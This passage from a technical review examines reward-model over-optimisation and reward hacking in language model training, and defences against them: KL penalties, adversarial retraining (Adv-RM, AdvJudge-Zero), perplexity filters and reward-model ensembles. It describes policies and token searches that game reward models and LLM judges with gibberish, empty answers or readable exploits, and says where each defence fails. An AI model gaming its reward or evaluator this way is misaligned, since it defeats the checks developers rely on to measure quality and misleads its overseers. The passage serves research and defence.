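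That is a small gain in reward for such an unlikely string. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by about 0.02 points. With the same divergence, a policy could give only responses that rank in the top one in 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward looks light-tailed, but they note a stronger search might find higher rewards.

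TOMPA's strings have far higher rewards, though on a different model and scale. Whether they suggest a heavy tail depends on their KL cost. At 28,300 nats they earn about 0.001 points per nat, which gives a policy little reason to use them. At 764 nats they would earn over 30 times as much. Even then, a heavy tail would require rewards to keep rising faster than the cost as strings become less likely, and one set of strings can't establish that. (Strictly speaking, a model that reads texts of limited length has a highest possible reward, so its tail can only look heavy over some range.)

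Kwa and colleagues also built an example in which the failure does occur. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a reward model's score plus an artificial error that grew extremely fast with the number of times "the" appeared. They treated the unmodified score as true quality and adjusted the penalty during training to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text with more "the" than usual. By the end, its responses contained a very large number of them, and the combined reward exceeded a billion.

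This run started from ordinary text and used no substitution table, so it shows how a policy can move gradually from prose to nonsense under a KL penalty. The policy reached nonsense because each extra "the" immediately increased the reward and the artificial error was enormous. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward would have prevented the failure.

### Over-optimisation in readable text

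The hopeful theorem assumes that a reward model's errors are independent of quality, and real reward models seem to violate that assumption. Researchers had seen over-optimisation in language models well before anyone ran a token search on a reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to write summaries, using KL penalties of different strengths. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less while the reward model kept predicting improvement, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

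Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, which labelled the data for training the reward models under study. They then optimised against those models and watched the gold score. For reinforcement learning, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

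$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at its starting level at $d=e^{a/b}$. If $a/b$ were 3, for example, quality would peak at a KL divergence of about 55 nats and all the improvement would be gone by 403.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a policy to find odd inputs to a scoring network.

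More recent work suggests how early the improvement runs out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show in a simplified model that the achievable gain in quality grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\;\ln M\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, more divergence brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula also fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

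The natural logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6. Constants and the diversity of prompts shift the limit, but it is still tiny compared with the 1,340 nats for the Starling string. Over a 200-token answer, 12.6 nats is 0.06 nats per token, so a policy that has moved that far still writes text the reference model finds quite likely. The policy therefore tends to exhaust the useful part of the reward while its answers are still readable. If developers stop training there, the policy never produces strange token strings. If they continue, quality can fall for ordinary reasons long before the policy writes gibberish.

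### How often training omits the penalty

How far a policy can drift depends partly on whether developers use the penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, they usually do when the reward model is trained on human preferences.

Practice is more divided when the reward comes from checking answers, as in mathematics and programming. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), some recent methods drop the penalty to allow larger changes in the policy, while other researchers argue that a well-designed penalty improves both stability and reasoning. Huang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues trained without a penalty, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a reward-hacking experiment that also omitted it. These examples show that omitting the penalty is common in research on verified answers, but they don't show how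 often developers omit it when training their products. Researchers who study exploits also have a reason to leave the penalty out, because it might prevent the exploits they want to study.

The penalty may also give less protection than its inclusion in the objective suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like stopping training early, and they set it to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. A short run without a penalty could therefore be safer than a long run with a weak one.

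The riskiest combination is a learned reward model, a long run and no penalty. Developers who move from mathematics to open-ended tasks such as creative writing could create it by keeping their training settings and replacing the answer checker with a reward model. TOMPA's policy learned to write gibberish under the same conditions, except that TOMPA also used a substitution table.

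## What protects a scoring model if discreteness does not?

A KL penalty can keep a policy away from a reward model's errors, but it leaves the errors in place. Developers can instead retrain the model on inputs that fool it, reject text that looks improbable, or combine the scores of several models. The sparse-autoencoder corrections described earlier adjust the score without retraining. A defence that stops a fixed set of bad inputs may still fail against a search that takes the defence into account, so the kind of test each defence has passed matters.

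### Making two reward models disagree

Bukharin and colleagues developed a method called Adv-RM, which looks for responses that one reward model (the target) scores well and another scores very badly. They train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

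$R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the other model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response scoring below $T(x)$ always receives a lower reward than one scoring above it.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. With $\lambda=10$, a response that scores 0.5 on the target and −3 on the other model gets a reward of 30.5, while a response that scores 2 on both gets −18. The reward therefore mainly favors text that the other model scores very low, and the threshold rules out text that both models score low. On training prompts, the attack met the stricter of their two success tests 93% of the time. Weighting the two models equally cut this to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

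In the main simulation, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human values and labelled the training data for two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which differed only in the random seed that set the order of that data. Adv-RM made four attempts at each of 128 held-out prompts and kept the attempt on which the models disagreed most. It succeeded on every prompt, even by the stricter test. Swapping words for synonyms succeeded on 18.8% of prompts by the looser test and on none by the stricter one.

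Ordinary over-optimisation succeeded even less often by the looser test. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on the target's reward for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and it produced successful attacks on 7.6% of prompts, or 1.3% by the stricter test. Many of its responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A deliberate search could find serious errors in the target for every prompt, but ordinary training rarely found them. The run lasted only 150 steps, so it is weak evidence about longer runs.

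They also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four raters compared 50 pairs of responses for each method without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the raters judged the attack successful.

| Reward model | Synonym swaps | Over-optimised policy | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
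| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

The three models had different weaknesses. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to responses without punctuation. Attacks found on one model worked weakly or not at all on another.

Language models were less reliable than people at judging these attacks. People judged 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model successful, but Llama 405B judged only 24% successful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses may also fool language model judges. A developer who relies on such a judge to check for over-optimisation could miss it.

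### Retraining on the attacks

The defence turns each successful attack into a training pair, with an ordinary response as the winner and the adversarial response as the loser. Nobody has to label the pairs, because Bukharin and colleagues kept only responses on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly and assumed that these were bad. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

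With real preference data, policies trained on the retrained 8-billion-parameter reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional reward model. In the simulation, the policies' best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality lasted longer. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%.

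Two rounds of Adv-RM triple the compute of a conventional run, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. The conventional run uses 32 to train the reward model and 192 to train the policy. Each round adds another 192 for the attacking policy and 32 for the new reward model.

RRM, a much simpler method that adds responses from other prompts to the reward model's training data, was a strong competitor to Adv-RM. In the simulation, these off-topic responses never fooled the original reward model, but training a reward model on them still made policy training more stable. Adv-RM's runs stayed stable even longer, and a developer could use both methods together.

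Each round of Adv-RM attacks the newly trained model, so the search adapts to the defence, but it is the same kind of search every time. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the examples. A reward model trained on them may have learned to resist only a few kinds of bad response.

### Does the protection extend to other gibberish?

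Nobody seems to have tested Adv-RM's retrained models on gibberish from other searches. Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not try standard attacks on these models. The attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* produced strings that outscored GPT-5's answers, but the paper leaves training on such strings to future work. Those strings are unlike most of Adv-RM's examples, which are readable text.

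The closest evidence comes from Tamber and colleagues, who trained reward models on the products of token search. For each response $y$ in the training data, they made an altered copy $y'$ and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;R(x,y')-R(x,y)\big)^2.$$

The penalty applies only when the alteration raises the score, and $w$ sets the penalty's strength. Depending on the run, the alteration was a simple random edit, a gradient-guided token swap or an inserted unrelated sentence. Another run trained the model to rank responses correctly after small shifts in their embeddings. The shifted embeddings need not correspond to any real token.

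They then ran their searches from scratch against each retrained 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often a search made a rejected response outscore the chosen one, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Added training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
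| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| Embedding shifts | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) |
| All four | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

Training on gradient-guided swaps nearly tripled the number of steps that a gradient-guided search needed, and the search failed on almost a third of the responses, even though training used only one step of alteration and the attack could use 512. But swaps proposed by a masked language model, which read more naturally, still succeeded 97% of the time against the model with all four kinds of training. As before, some of these successes may not be errors. Protection carried over only partly to other kinds of attack, as it did for the classifiers that Howe and colleagues retrained.

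Training on embedding shifts helped least against attacks that use real tokens. One likely reason is that these shifts are much smaller than most token swaps. A model can therefore be stable close to each token's embedding and still make large errors at the embedding of a neighboring token.

The combined training also modestly improved the policies. Tamber and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter policy with an ordinary reward model and another with a retrained one, then used Gemini 3 Flash to compare their answers. At a KL penalty weight of 0.02, the policy from the retrained model won 46.1% of comparisons and the other won 39.9%. The winning policy also stayed closer to the reference model. A more strongly hardened reward model produced equally good policies even though it was slightly worse at predicting preferences, so the benefit probably came from its robustness.

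### What judges learn from bad examples

Studies of language model judges show more clearly how the choice of training examples limits the protection. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. A typical fragment restates the problem's goal without solving it. After training on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples, their judges almost never accepted the ten trivial test answers, none of which had appeared in training. Agreement with human graders stayed high.

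The defence had worked well beyond its own examples, but *AdvJudge-Zero* later tested the smaller of these judges with strings that a wider search had found on other models. For about 9% to 10% of the problems in two mathematics sets, at least one of these strings fooled the judge.

*AdvJudge-Zero* also retrained judges on strings from its own search, which uses no gradients. For a 30-billion-parameter judge based on Qwen3, retraining cut the rate at which strings from other model families fooled it from 98.3% to 0.4%. For Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama 3, the same method raised the rate slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%. Few of its training strings were of the kind that caused most of the remaining errors. Giving nine kinds of string equal weight in training lowered the rate to 10.0%.

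The variety of the training strings mattered more than their number or strength. Training Omni-Judge on ten strings chosen to cover all nine kinds reduced the rate to 4.0%. Training it on the ten strings that had worked on the most problems raised the rate sharply, to 98.2%. These figures come from single training runs, but the gap is very large. A developer who collects only the most successful attacks could end up with a weaker judge.

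A new search against the retrained Qwen3 judge found no string that fooled it among 807 candidates. None of 50 candidates fooled the retrained Omni-Judge either, but this is weak evidence that retraining helped, because a similar search had found hardly any general attack strings for Omni-Judge before retraining.

Reinforcement learning was a more demanding test. Eight of the 20 training runs with the original Qwen3 judge collapsed into wrong answers, but none did with the retrained judge. Most of the accepted wrong answers in the original runs were empty, and their number fell from 11,594 to 74. In these runs, training the judge on one kind of bad input also protected it against another kind that the policy found by itself. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find other inputs that the retrained judge wrongly accepts.

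### Adversarial training for process reward models

A process reward model has to detect mistakes that look reasonable, so gibberish may not be the most useful training material. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to produce plausible mistakes while the reward model learns to detect them. The generator rewrites a correct step from a mathematical solution. It earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model detects the mistake, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for an incorrect one.

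Training alternates between the two models, which each have 8 billion parameters. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps and half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still detect old mistakes. In one problem about a die, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated the probability for each case correctly but took a plain average instead of a weighted one.

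A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its algebra, numbers, units and other features with those of the original. It also requires the new step to stay close to the original in wording, meaning and length. These checks make the labels more reliable, but they exclude gibberish, empty answers and most irrelevant text. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy that earned full reward with one sentence promising to solve the problem. This generator would rarely, if ever, produce such an example.

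Juneja and colleagues used the finished reward model to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the best competing process reward model. Simple averages of their published results give a gain of about 2.3 points. Their largest gain on problems unlike the training data was 5.3 points. Training took 72 GPU hours, compared with 60 for the competitor.

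The results from reinforcement learning are more relevant to over-optimisation. A 12-billion-parameter policy trained with the new reward model solved 86.8% of the problems on one benchmark, against 83.0% for a policy trained with the competing model and 80.0% for one rewarded only for correct final answers. The policy became more accurate while optimising the reward, though this doesn't show how the reward model would respond to a token search. The reward model still missed some mathematical errors, such as applying a theorem whose conditions didn't hold.

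### Fluency filters

Most strings from gradient-guided searches look nothing like ordinary writing, so a filter can look for improbable text. It runs a language model over the text and computes the perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. The filter rejects the text if the perplexity is above a chosen limit. A windowed filter applies the same test to short stretches, because a long fluent passage can hide a short burst of gibberish in the average.

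A perplexity limit of 1,000 would catch the string that Kwa and colleagues found, which has a perplexity of about 24,000, but it would miss all of *AdvJudge-Zero*'s strings, whose perplexities are at most 100. It would also miss most readable exploits, such as repeating the prompt or writing only the opening of a solution.

A perplexity filter that uses the reference model overlaps heavily with a KL penalty. If a policy always gives the same $n$-token response, its KL divergence from the reference model is $n\ln\text{PPL}$, where PPL is the response's perplexity under that model. Both defences therefore mainly exclude strings to which the reference model assigns low probability.

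*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested perplexity filters on GCG attacks against chatbots, including attacks that took the filter into account. GCG had trouble finding strings that were both effective and fluent, and its success rate fell. The filter also flagged some harmless prompts. These results are good evidence that perplexity filters help against the 2023 version of GCG, but weaker evidence that they help against searches that build their strings from likely tokens.

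Howe and colleagues examined one such search, BEAST, on spam and harmlessness classifiers. It raised the average perplexity of 9 of the 21 texts and the maximum perplexity of only 2. Perplexity varied so much among ordinary texts that any limit would either miss many attacks or block many harmless texts. Howe and colleagues concluded that a perplexity filter might help alongside other defences but is not practical by itself.

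Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise found, when testing for malicious instructions in emails, that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly on one that produces readable text. The report also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. This is a serious drawback for reward models, because policies often have to write code and mathematics.

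Filters have also failed to protect language model judges. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of three detectors, two of them based on perplexity, on text that a search had optimised to sway a judge. The detectors missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks.

### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different errors, combining their scores should reduce the gain from exploiting any one model's errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of $k$ models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

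Suppose five models each give a good answer 2 points. Four of them give a gibberish string 1 point, but the fifth gives it 10. The gibberish wins if we rank by mean score, because its mean is 2.8. It loses if we rank by lowest score, which is 1 for the gibberish. It also loses if we subtract a tenth of the variance from the mean, because its variance is about 13 and its score drops to 1.5. But if all five models gave the gibberish 10 points, it would win under all three rules.

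The same limit appears if one splits each model's score into true quality $Q$, an error $s$ that all the models share, and an error $\varepsilon_i$ of its own:

$$R_i=Q+s+\varepsilon_i,\qquad R_i-R_j=\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j.$$

Averaging more models shrinks their individual errors if those errors are independent, but it leaves the shared error $s$ unchanged. Because $s$ also cancels out of every difference between models, disagreement cannot reveal it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a more general mathematical treatment of this point.

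Reward models do share errors in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because all members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Separate pretraining is expensive, and many developers start from the same few public models. The word preferences that Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced to Llama and Gemma suggest that reward models built on the same base would share some biases.

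Penalising disagreement can also lower the scores of good responses. In a simulation by Bukharin and colleagues, the correlation between quality and disagreement between two reward models was −0.70 for Adv-RM's attacks but only −0.05 for ordinary responses. Extreme disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but small amounts mostly add noise to the reward. When they trained policies, training stayed stable for longer with Adv-RM than with ensembles that used the mean or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

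Adv-RM's attacks transfer weakly, which suggests that a second, differently built reward model would catch many strings found by attacking the first. Training a policy on the models' combined score is a harder test, because the policy can learn to produce responses that all of them overrate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve mathematics problems using the combined verdicts of several language models. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator.

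Taking a majority vote over several runs of one judge gives even less protection, since every vote comes from the same network. Zhao and colleagues found that voting did not reliably stop judges from accepting trivial answers and sometimes made the problem worse.

These tests of ensembles used reinforcement learning or picked the best of several sampled responses, so they don't show how well an ensemble would withstand a token search aimed at its combined score. Adv-RM detects bad responses by disagreement between reward models. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore miss a bad response that every model scores highly, and retraining cannot then correct the error.
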